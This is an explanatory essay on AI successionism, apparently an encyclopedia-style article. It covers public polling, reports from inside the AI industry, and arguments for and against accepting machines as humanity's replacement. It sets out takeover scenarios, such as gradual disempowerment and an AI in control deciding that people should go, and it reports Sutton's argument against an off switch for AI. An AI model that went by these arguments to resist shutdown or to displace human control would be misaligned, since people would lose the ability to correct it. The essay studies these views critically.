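# Why some people welcome the prospect of being surpassed by machine minds

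## What does it mean to welcome being surpassed by machine minds?

At a birthday party in California's Napa Valley in July 2015, Google's chief executive, Larry Page, told the entrepreneur Elon Musk that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future (Metz, Weise and colleagues, *Ego, fear and money*, 2023).

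Many people who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) treat machines overtaking humanity as a danger. Others, some of whom build AI systems, look forward to it, defend it or have made their peace with it. They have different futures in mind. Some picture people living comfortably under wise machine rulers, some hope to become machines, and some accept a world with no people in it. Their feelings also vary, from enthusiasm to near indifference. Asking why people hold such a view, or whether it is right, makes little sense without first knowing which future they mean and what they feel about it.

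### Basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the most capable humans at nearly every intellectual task, from scientific research to persuasion. The term refers only to ability, so a superintelligence could be well disposed towards people or indifferent to them, and could have a rich inner life or none.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue, and researchers also use the word for the work of achieving that match. The definition does not specify which people. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who also runs a healthcare start-up, raises this problem in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He points out that an AI system may be aligned in the sense of obeying its user even if that user does not much care whether humanity survives.

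Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct, stop or steer AI systems, and did not choose this. A country that voted to put a machine in charge would have given control away rather than lost it, even if nobody could later reverse the vote. Control could also pass to machines in ways that fall between a vote and a seizure of power. In a personal forecast from 2024, Critch put the chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (machines that can do whatever a human mind can do) and die out as a result at about 35%. He gave a further 50% chance that humanity would survive that stage but gradually cede the Earth to such machines and die out that way. He calls this slower process "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans".

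A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Most people would say that a dog is one and a car is not, because beating a dog wrongs the dog itself, while smashing a car wrongs only its owner. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral patient. A common answer is consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, and on this view great intelligence is not enough. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the essayist Scott Alexander gives the extreme example of a machine that kills all humans and turns the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. It is far more capable than humanity, but it is not conscious and has no interest in art or philosophy. If consciousness is what counts, nothing could be good or bad for such a machine.

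Page's insult relates to this last term. It was an accusation of speciesism (the usual spelling), which means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species.

### Four outcomes

At the mildest, a person might welcome a world in which machines are smarter than humans but humans remain in charge. Chess already looks like this. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, as Alexander recounts, grandmasters working with chess programs could still beat programs playing alone. Now the human partner adds nothing, but people still play chess and organise the tournaments. Someone can be delighted by the thought of machines that do better science than any human without wanting machines to take charge.

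A further step is government by machines, in which AI systems make the decisions that shape the future and humans go on living under them. In a modest version, AI systems do the work of ministries and agencies, perhaps more honestly than officials do, while people still choose the general direction. In a fuller version, the machines act on their own judgement about public affairs and even about how individuals should live. A population could arrive at either version by choice, or by relying on machine advice a little more each year until nobody remembers how to do without it.

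Merging means that humans become part of machine minds or turn into them. According to Metz and colleagues, Page expected this. Musk, who took humanity's side at the party, also wants to join humans to machines. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports his testimony in an Oakland court that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aims at AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis". Alexander distinguishes an implant that works like a calculator inside the head from a true merger, which would rewire every part of the brain until it was unclear in what sense it still belonged to the same person. Some people imagine a more radical route, copying a mind into a computer and leaving the body behind. Whether the copy would be the same person is an old and unsettled question in philosophy.

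Replacement means that machines exist and humans do not, which can happen without violence. In the happier of Alexander's two stories, humans and AIs live together peacefully for a time, some of them merge, and the machines and cyborgs then leave to colonise the galaxy. The remaining humans stay on Earth or die out, possibly because they have come to prefer artificial partners to each other. The machines and cyborgs remember them fondly, make art that no human could follow, argue about politics and build monuments to the great robots of the past. The unhappy story is about an AI that makes paperclips. Humans can disappear in both stories, and he expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between them. Someone who says only that replacement would be fine has therefore left out the most important part, which is what would replace humans.

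### Who decides, and whose experiences count

Rudolf Laine works at the AI company Thinking Machines, according to his profile at MATS, an AI safety research programme. In 2026 he distinguished between who steers the world and who is there to experience it, which sorts these outcomes further.

In control succession, AI systems make the decisions that shape the future instead of humans, though humans may go on living, and may live well. In experiential succession, AI systems replace humans as the beings whose experiences make the world matter. The underlying idea is that a universe of bare rock would contain nothing good or bad, because nothing would go well or badly for anyone in it. Humans, and probably other animals, now have the experiences that give the world its value, and machines would take over that role.

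Laine uses his labels for opinions about these changes. A control successionist thinks that human judgement should not steer the future. An experiential successionist thinks that a universe containing only machine experience would still have moral worth, and could be better than a human one. Someone can hold the first opinion and reject the second. Holding the second without the first is harder to make sense of, since people who no longer exist cannot make decisions, although machines might keep carrying out a plan that humans had left them.

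| Outcome | Who steers the future | Whose experiences remain | Type of succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter machines, humans in charge | Humans | Humans, animals, perhaps some machines | None |
| Machines govern | AI systems | Humans, animals, perhaps some machines | Control |
| Merging | Combined minds | Combined minds | Depends on how much of the human survives |
| Replacement by conscious machines | AI systems | AI systems, perhaps animals | Control and experiential |
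| Replacement by machines without experience | AI systems | No one's, unless animals survive | Control only |

In the bottom row, unconscious machines outlive humanity and take over the planet, but nothing replaces humans as the beings for whom things matter. Someone who favours experiential succession has good reason to dread this outcome, and may dread it as much as any defender of humanity does.

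In a later essay, Alexander draws a different distinction, between successionism and handoverism, based on whose interests come first. His successionist thinks that AIs should take over even if they kill humans or override their interests. A handoverist puts human interests first and thinks that well-meaning AI systems in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, has sketched several forms that government by AI might take, and complains that critics lump the two camps together. In Laine's terms, a handoverist favours some form of control succession for the sake of human beings and need not favour experiential succession.

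Handoverists and successionists can look alike, because both might vote to give an AI system the powers of a president. But they would disagree if the system concluded that the world would be better without people, which the handoverist would take as proof that the handover had failed.

### Where the word "successionism" comes from

In his 2024 essay, Critch introduced the word "for lack of a better term" to name an attitude he opposes. He was describing how humanity might die out after learning to build obedient AI. In his account, companies automate mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and the other industries that machines need to maintain and reproduce themselves. Once those industries can run without human workers or customers, industries that serve only humans, such as healthcare and farming, wither. He argues that technical work on making AI obedient would not prevent this,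 because some of the people giving the orders would not mind the result.

He called the attitude of those people successionism. He defined it as accepting machines as a successor species that replaces humanity, and specified that this meant more than accepting AI as a new form of life. By his definition, a successionist expects the machines to lead to human extinction within the lifetimes of people now living, and accepts that.

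Writers have since used the word "successionism" more broadly. Laine's control successionist, unlike Critch's successionist, may expect humans to survive. For comparing arguments, the most useful definition is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, even if humans disappear. This definition drops Critch's time limit and requires a judgement, so it excludes people who expect extinction and have merely stopped fighting it.

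### Four attitudes

The word "welcome" can also cover several attitudes towards machine succession. Someone who actively desires it would be disappointed if it did not happen, and may work to bring it about. Someone who approves of it on principle has concluded that it would be good, or at least permissible, but may not long for it or do anything to hasten it. Someone who calmly accepts it expects it and is at peace with it, without necessarily having concluded that it is good. Resignation can look like calm acceptance, but a resigned person thinks the outcome is bad and has given up hope of preventing it.

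People's attitudes to their own death divide in much the same way. A very ill person may long for death. A healthy philosopher may argue that a life with an end is better than one without, yet still take care to avoid danger. Many old people are at peace with dying but would happily live another ten years.

One way to tell the attitudes apart is to ask how each person would respond to a safe and free method of keeping humans in charge forever. Someone who desires machine rule would reject it. Someone who believes machine rule would be better would also reject it, if consistent, though someone who thinks it merely permissible could go either way. The calm person might well accept it, without much urgency, and the resigned person would seize it. No such method exists, and what people say in public often fits more than one of the four descriptions. For example, Alexander quotes a press report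 of a statement on the website of effective accelerationism, a movement begun in 2022 that wants AI developed as fast as possible: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Someone could hold this view without wanting either gone.

Approval can also come with conditions. Alexander writes that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly separate individuals, and most willing if they did not want to replace humanity by force. He is far from wanting humanity to be replaced, but he does not rule it out.

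Accounts of the Napa Valley quarrel differ on whether Page hoped that humans would merge with machines or approved of, or at least did not object to, machines replacing them. In the newspaper account by Metz and colleagues, Page describes a merger followed by open competition among many kinds of mind. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified in court in 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. The newspaper's reporters had spoken to two guests at the party, whereas Musk was recalling an opponent's words about a decade later, in a lawsuit in which his fears about AI formed part of his case. The date is also uncertain, since Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, connects the disagreement with a birthday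 celebration in 2013. The story is good evidence that the two men disagreed about AI, but rather weak evidence of exactly what Page believed.

### Reasons and causes

Someone who asks why a person holds a view may want to know the person's reasons or the causes of the belief. Reasons are the considerations the person offers in favour of the view, which other people can examine and find good or bad. Causes are whatever in the person's temperament, work, company or circumstances led them to believe it. Suppose an engineer says that conscious machines could live better lives than humans do, and a colleague remarks that the engineer earns a living by building such machines. The colleague may have found the cause of the belief, but has not addressed whether machines could live better lives.

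Critch's list of attitudes that lead to successionism includes both reasons and causes. The idea that AI systems are humanity's children can be a reason, because a person can argue from it (children rightly outlive their parents) and a critic can reply. Shortsightedness can only be a cause, because nobody defends human extinction by citing their own failure to think ahead. Misanthropy can be both. The claim that humans do great harm is open to debate, but anger at humanity may also move someone who has never considered that claim.

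Causes can also operate on whole groups. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit treats cultural change as a vast search in which people recombine and alter the ideas they meet, most variants die out, and a few spread because they ease a tension that many people feel. An idea could spread this way whether or not it was true.

Explaining what causes people to welcome being surpassed by machine minds can tempt a critic to dismiss their view without assessing their arguments. Philosophers call an explanation of how people came to hold a belief "debunking" when it is meant to weaken confidence in that belief. Such explanations sometimes succeed. If a person would have believed the same thing whatever the facts were, their believing it tells others very little about whether it is true. But many causes count in a belief's favour. For example, a woman who thinks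 it is raining because she has looked out of the window has a very good reason to think so. Even when debunking succeeds, the arguments for the belief still need to be assessed. The method can also be applied to anyone's views. People who want humanity to continue have causes for wanting it, among them an evolved attachment to their own kind, but that doesn't prove them wrong.

Studying people's reasons for a view takes different evidence from studying its causes. For reasons, it is usually enough to read what the view's defenders have written and test their arguments. Causes are harder to establish because people are often poor judges of what moves them, and an explanation that seems to fit a stranger may still be false. Surveys, experiments and comparisons between groups can show that a motive is common or tends to go with a certain opinion, but not that it moved any particular person.

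## Who holds this view, and how common is it?

Nobody knows how many people would accept AI taking humanity's place. Pollsters have asked Americans whether they want AI systems in charge, and psychologists have asked people how bad human extinction would be, but nobody appears to have asked a representative sample, in any published poll, whether replacement by AI would be acceptable. There is even less evidence about the AI industry, and most of it comes from journalists' reports and insiders' impressions. The available evidence suggests that successionism is a minority view among both the public and AI developers. Handing control to AI systems while humans live on has more support, though most Americans seem to reject that too.

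### Public opinion on AI in charge

The polling firm Blue Rose Research has come closest to asking people directly whether they hold this view. It asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Respondents were objecting to more than the risk of being killed, because in these futures AI had worked as its makers hoped and people were still alive. The firm also asked about a world without work, which 65% rejected and 20% welcomed, while 15% were unsure. A similar share may well have been undecided about a world run by superintelligent AI, so the 41% who did not reject it did not necessarily welcome it.

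Other recent surveys had similar results. About eight in ten US adults told the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. Growing familiarity with AI does not seem to have made people want to be governed by it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, yet respondents still preferred humans to make consequential decisions.

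In the autumn of 2025, the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and the pollster Rasmussen surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. According to the institute's *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025), 41% supported giving advanced AI systems authority over most public policy decisions. The journalist Sharyl Attkisson reports in *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) that 35% of those surveyed would let an AI system control all of the world's largest militaries, while 56% were opposed.

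Age may explain part of the difference, although people under 30 were more worried about AI than people over 60 in the Associated Press-NORC poll. Wording probably matters too, because the military question mentioned a possible benefit, fewer war casualties, while Blue Rose asked about living in a world run by a superintelligence. These answers are about control succession, so a voter's willingness to let an AI system set tax policy doesn't show what they think about human extinction.

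The AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) survey comes nearer to the idea of machines as successors, because it covers AI that can feel. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) combined the survey's 2021 and 2023 rounds, with 3,500 respondents in all. They found that 69% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI, which is what experiential successionists hope for, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. If sentient AI did exist, 38% supported giving it legal rights, though supporting those rights doesn't imply wanting machines to succeed humanity.

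The Sentience Institute, the nonprofit research organisation that runs the survey, also found that only 27% of respondents in 2023 trusted the creators of an AI to maintain control of current and future versions. This figure measures confidence in the creators, and people who expect them to lose control may dread the result. The answers are three years old, which is a long time in this field, and the institute has run further rounds since.

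Most polls on the subject measure worry. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. The others cannot be counted as successionists, because they probably include people who think AI will never be powerful enough and people who trust the safeguards. Any who would not mind being replaced gave the same answer, so the poll does not show how many there are.

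### Public opinion on human extinction

Psychologists have studied how people judge the end of humanity, though without mentioning a machine successor. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber ran a series of studies with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. In the first, 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad when asked to choose between "bad" and "not bad". The other 40 are weak evidence of how many people would not object to humanity's disappearance, because the sample was small, the question gave no cause of extinction, and nobody asked them what they had in mind. Pessimism may account for some of their answers, since participants who expected a worse future tended to find extinction less bad.

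The later studies used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked no catastrophe as best and the death of everyone as worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the step from no deaths to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was worse. Far more people die in the first step, but only the second ends humanity's future. Someone who picks the second step therefore finds extinction "uniquely bad", meaning bad in a way that the number of deaths does not explain.

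Few people picked it unprompted. The researchers gave other randomly chosen groups altered versions of the story, and the share rose.

| Version of the story | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
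| People die, and survivors would have reached a utopia | 77% | 67% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.*

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people given the plain version think mainly about the victims and neglect the lost future. The infertility version is the most relevant to AI, because some successionists imagine humanity dying out peacefully. Removing the killing from the story made British participants more likely to see extinction as a special loss. The increase in the American sample was too small to rule out chance.

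The utopia result seems to count against successionism, since people mind extinction most when the future would have been wonderful. A successionist could reply that the wonderful future might still happen, with machines living in it. The study can't settle this, because participants read only about a human utopia, and they read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Happy machines that preserved human learning might console them if they were mourning a good future in general, but not if they were mourning a good future for human beings.

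In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman and colleagues report five studies of how much people want to prevent human extinction. The 2,147 participants, from the United States and China, considered prevention a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but participants said the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. People can rank extinction below other problems without accepting it. The researchers also found these priorities hard to shift by reasoning with people, which is some reason to doubt that philosophical argument alone could quickly change the public's mind.

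### Reports from inside the AI industry

The most detailed evidence about people who work on AI is an eyewitness report by the journalist Sigal Samuel, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so valuable that its makers would willingly let it decide the future. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Samuel had to agree not to name anyone except the keynote speakers.

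The guests held different opinions. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist looked forward to merging humans with AI and letting the AI direct its own evolution. The biologist expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company went further and said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that most people in the room disagreed.

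Samuel's report shows that there are successionists inside at least one leading AI company and that employees of several are willing to spend an evening discussing the idea. It doesn't show how many successionists there are. Carson attended without sharing the view, so attendance doesn't measure support, and the researcher who was content with human extinction is only one person. Vox calls successionism "not a fringe view" and highly influential. The guest list is some evidence of influence, but a view can have well-placed supporters and still be rare.

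The writer David A. Price reached a more cautious judgement in a *Wall Street Journal* essay of October 2025, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts at length. Price used the term "cheerful apocalyptics" for people in AI who are untroubled by the thought that machines might push humanity aside, and described theirs as a niche position with influential believers. His examples include Larry Page and Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Price also asked Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, how common the idea was. Lanier had constantly heard such sentiments when AI researchers met at dinners and parties, but thought few people believed them. Both could be true, because people often enjoy discussing ideas they do not hold.

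Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has conducted long off-the-record interviews with researchers at the leading companies, has a similar impression. In a conversation recorded in June 2026, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026), she recalls a man at a conference who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after superintelligence arrives. Another influential figure told her that he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. She calls such views "successionist-lite": they involve indifference to human control, or a preference for machine control, but not necessarily a wish for human extinction. She does not think they are common in the AI companies. Her opinion deserves some weight because she has spoken to researchers with many different politics,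 and she finds the attitude alarming, so she has no obvious reason to play it down.

Ruxandra Teslo, who reported the Blue Rose results, had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she published *Handing over humanity* (2026). She too thought successionism was neither popular nor common there, although she had overheard people say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed. Handoverism seemed to her much more widespread. An employee of one large AI company told her that he didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but saw no alternative, which is closer to resignation than to welcome. If her impression is right, most Americans reject a future that many people in the industry count among the better outcomes.

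Andrew Critch is the only one of these observers to give numbers, which are his personal estimates. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he expects between 1% and 10% of humans to tolerate an economy that gradually does without people, until they themselves are dead and AI systems have replaced them. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably does not deserve to survive.

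Critch can draw on hundreds of conversations, far more than most commentators, but they are not a survey. He did not pick his colleagues at random or ask them all the same question, and people tend to remember shocking remarks better than dull ones. His figure for humanity as a whole is also a forecast of what people will tolerate, and it includes anyone who would pursue private goals at humanity's expense, many of whom would not be glad to be surpassed. Even taken at face value, the range is wide, from 1% of the world's population (about 80 million people) to 10% (about 800 million).

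All these counts depend on who qualifies. The philosopher Émile P. Torres complains in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label obscures a larger group. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate AI systems but want "posthumans", transformed versions of themselves who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds, to take over from the biological species. Including them would greatly increase the number of people counted as supporting humanity's replacement. But they want to be among the successors, so a figure that combined them with people who would be content to vanish would describe neither group well.

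### Why visible supporters are a poor guide to numbers

People who attend a symposium on replacing humanity have chosen to be there. An earlier meeting in San Francisco drew about 100 people, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025). Faggella told a reporter beforehand, in remarks reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that the event was about a "posthuman transition" and not about AI that would forever serve as a tool. That description would attract sympathisers and put off many others.

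Suppose, for example, that 5,000 people in a city work on AI and that 2% of them, or 100, would welcome replacement. If half of those 100 attend the symposium, but only 1% of the other 4,900 do, the room will contain 50 successionists and 49 other people. A view held by 2% of the city's AI workers would then have a majority at the symposium.

Something like this seems to have happened, in the opposite direction, at a Harvard University event about the dangers of AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience with AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Before the event, the typical audience member put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50%, while the median among the researchers was 5%. According to the paper, likely causes of the gap include self-selection, changes in the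 question's wording, and the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

Social media and news reporting filter opinions again. Price first came across the idea in a repost of something Sutton had written on X. A startling post about human extinction spreads further than a mild one about keeping people in charge, and reporters then look for people who will defend the startling view. A headline can exaggerate that view further. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarised Price's essay, but Sutton had spoken openly and said only that humanity's end would be acceptable if humans were really holding the universe back.

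There may also be more private sympathisers than public ones, which would bias the count in the other direction. Samuel's hosts knew that their view was taboo, and an employee of an AI company has good reason not to tell the public that human extinction would be fine. It is hard to say which bias is larger, so the number of visible supporters is not a reliable upper or lower limit.

Surveys reduce these problems but can introduce others. In 2024 the AIMS researchers gave their questions both to a nationally representative sample and to members of Prolific, an online panel that many psychologists use. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the panel members were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. They also saw less risk in AI and felt less moral concern for it, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic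 differences. A poll on replacement that relied on such a panel could be wrong in ways that are hard to predict.

### What a good survey would ask

A survey would do better to describe a specific outcome than to ask "Would you accept being replaced by AI?", because one respondent would think of losing a job and another of a massacre. It could ask: "Suppose that several centuries from now there are no humans left. Nobody killed them or forced them to die out; they gradually stopped having children. Conscious AI systems live on and have good lives. Would this outcome be good, bad or neither, or are you unsure?"

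Researchers could then change one detail at a time for randomly chosen groups, as Schubert and colleagues did with catastrophes. In one version the machines would have no experiences, in another they would take over by force, and in a third humans would live on but not make the important decisions. Comparing the answers would separate support for control succession from support for experiential succession, and would show how much that support depends on consent. Asking respondents whether they would prevent the outcome if doing so were easy and free would help to separate approval from calm acceptance or resignation.

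Researchers should put the same questions to the public and to AI developers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) offers a model, since it surveyed both AI researchers and members of the American public about machine experience. A large sample of specialists is feasible, since the 2023 survey that the Harvard study used for comparison reached 2,778 AI researchers. Employees of the leading companies would need a firm promise of anonymity.

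Rare opinions are hard to measure. If 3% of a random sample of 1,000 people accepted replacement, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. That is precise enough to rule out the top of Critch's range, but not to distinguish 3% from 2%. A few per cent of respondents in an online poll may also answer carelessly or as a joke, and they could outnumber the sincere successionists. Asking about the same outcome twice, once as something to accept and once as something to prevent, would help researchers find the people whose answers are consistent.

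## What reasons do its defenders give?

Defenders of successionism give four main arguments: machines are humanity's children, loyalty to humans is a prejudice, machine lives could be worth more than human ones, and the laws of physics point towards machines. Most of them argue in interviews, talks and posts, where premises often go unstated, and writing those premises out makes it easier to find the weak ones.

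### Machines as humanity's children

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument famous in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage that *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes, he calls future machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". In a 1989 article, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he described himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". He expected that machines would soon handle their own design and construction, and would then no longer need the society that had produced them.

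Richard Sutton, the Turing Award winner, uses the same likeness to argue against keeping AI systems under control. In the essay that Slashdot excerpts, he asks whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents guide and teach their children, he has said elsewhere, but the children eventually become beings in their own right. The argument runs roughly as follows:

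1. Advanced AI systems will be humanity's offspring, because people create them and teach them what people know.
2. Good parents let their offspring become independent and are glad for them to inherit the world.
3. So humanity should let AI systems become independent and be glad for them to inherit the world.

But parents do not owe their children their own lives. They leave the world to their children because they are going to die anyway. A woman has no duty to give her grown son her house just because he could make better use of it, let alone to die so that he can have it. If he attacked her, she could defend herself without being a bad parent. Sutton's button obscures this. Parents have no off switch for their children, but they have a great deal of control over small ones, and the law restrains violent adults. The second premise therefore supports freedom for AI systems under rules that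 protect everyone, including humans.

The comparison to a child is also weak in other ways. A human child has a body and emotions much like its parents' and spends years too weak to do much harm, among people who love and correct it. This is largely why parents can trust the adult it becomes. An AI system has no such childhood; a company trains it, largely on human writing, and can then run thousands of copies at full strength from the first day.

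Consent is a further difficulty. Two people who have a baby are deciding mainly for their own family, but developers who built a successor to humanity would be deciding for everyone. Many of those people already have children and expect them to inherit the future. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that successionists could overrule these parents mainly by force or trickery, and that neither would be legitimate.

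Some critics deny that machines would be our descendants at all. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* compares two ways a more intelligent species might succeed chimpanzees. In one, chimpanzees evolve into humans (strictly, the two share an ancestor). In the other, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might run the planet well, but they would not be the chimpanzees' descendants.

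A successionist can reply that the llamas learned nothing from the chimpanzees, while AI systems learn from centuries of human writing. Adoptive parents are still parents even though they share no recent ancestry with their child. Biological descent may also matter less over long periods. People living ten thousand years from now might have so little in common with anyone alive today that a machine trained on present-day books would seem the closer relative.

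This is a fair defence of the first premise, but it doesn't support the second, because adopted children have no claim on their parents' lives either. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher shows that the parental idea doesn't require replacement. He argues that making such beings could give people's lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after their makers had died. The offspring would only have to outlive their individual makers, as children usually do.

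### Preference for humans as a prejudice

When Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist, he was also making an argument. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, as Slashdot's extracts recount, has Page calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and saying that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. Truthdig adds that he accused a critic of treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon and not carbon. Written out, his case looks like this:

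1. It is wrong to give a being less moral weight merely because of its species or the material it is made of.
2. Conscious AI systems could resemble humans in every way that matters morally.
3. So their interests would count as much as human interests.
4. So it would be wrong to object if they took humanity's place.

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, rejects the first premise as it applies to species. He argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant, so people who favour humans need not believe, as critics often assume, that humanity has some special importance in the scheme of things. Humans are more important to other humans, which he finds unsurprising because humans are the ones doing the valuing.

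He also denies that this preference works like racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they made further claims, about intelligence for example, which were false and served to keep the system in place. "It's a human being" needs no such support. Rescuers who hear that people are inside a burning building set out at once, without first asking how rational or self-aware those people are.

The philosopher Peter Singer, best known for attacking speciesism, would judge how serious it is to kill a creature by traits of that kind rather than by its species. Williams asks why those traits should matter. If they matter because people value them, they have the same standing as being human, which people also value. If they matter because it is simply better that the universe should contain them, the argument again relies on the cosmic point of view.

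Williams ends with a story about benevolent, far-sighted aliens who have long experience of running peaceful societies. They conclude that human prejudices cannot be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who had given up all loyalty to the human species might have to agree. Williams writes that "Which side are you on?" then seems to be the only question left.

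*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Singer's answer: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would decide to remove humanity, but he would accept the verdict if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species is only a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, which have no moral significance. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon, and expects that this would not bother people much.

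Grau, who defends Williams, agrees with Savulescu about the silicon neighbours but draws a different lesson. He thinks the everyday idea of a human being has never depended on biochemistry, so people would still count their neighbours as human. That is a good answer to Savulescu, but if silicon people count as human because they share in human life, an AI system that had grown up in a family and argued with its relatives might have some claim to count too.

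Williams's comparison with racism is also less reassuring when applied to machines than to animals. He points out that the only question about animals is how humans should treat them, since animals cannot ask for a justification or understand one. A conscious AI system could do both, and Williams accepted that creatures able to answer back would raise an entirely new question. His essay gives people a reason to side with humanity when it is under threat, but it does not justify refusing to hear the machines' case.

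Page's conclusion does not follow even if Williams is wrong. Suppose a conscious AI system counts exactly as much as a person. Two neighbours also count equally, which is why neither may kill the other and move into the better house. People would likewise keep their rights to life, liberty and property if someone more advanced arrived. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Should The Future Be Human?*. He imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. He argues that calling this speciesist would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

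AI systems that nobody has built yet have even weaker grounds for complaint. A couple who stop at two children do not discriminate against a third child they never had. A rule against speciesism governs how people treat minds that exist or will exist, and does not oblige anyone to create them.

The rule would also apply to the machines. Williams discusses an argument by the philosopher Robert Nozick that people who claim a right to eat less intelligent animals must grant the same right to visitors who are cleverer than humans by the same margin. Someone who objects to humans disregarding weaker creatures can hardly add that stronger minds may disregard humans. Yet successionists sometimes combine the two ideas. Daniel Faggella, who organised the New York symposium on worthy successors, has written of a kind of AI that is "above man as man is above rodents", a claim about rank that an argument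 for equality cannot support.

A successionist might answer that replacement could be peaceful. If humans had fewer children and machines took their place, nobody would violate anyone's rights, and the only remaining objection would be a preference for human company. The right to life does not forbid a slow dying out. But people can want human descendants without insulting machines, just as parents can hope for grandchildren without belittling other people's. To show that people should give up this wish, a successionist has to show that a future without humans would be much better.

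### More valuable successors

Faggella suggested at the symposium that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame further, and produce bliss and forms of moral value that humans cannot imagine, he saw no reason to insist that humanity remain the torch. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future".

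*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, begins with people's duties to future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for a small gain now if later generations would suffer badly for it. But a large change in policy also changes who meets whom and which children they have. The people living in the hotter world would not have existed without the pollution, so they could not complain that it had made them worse off.

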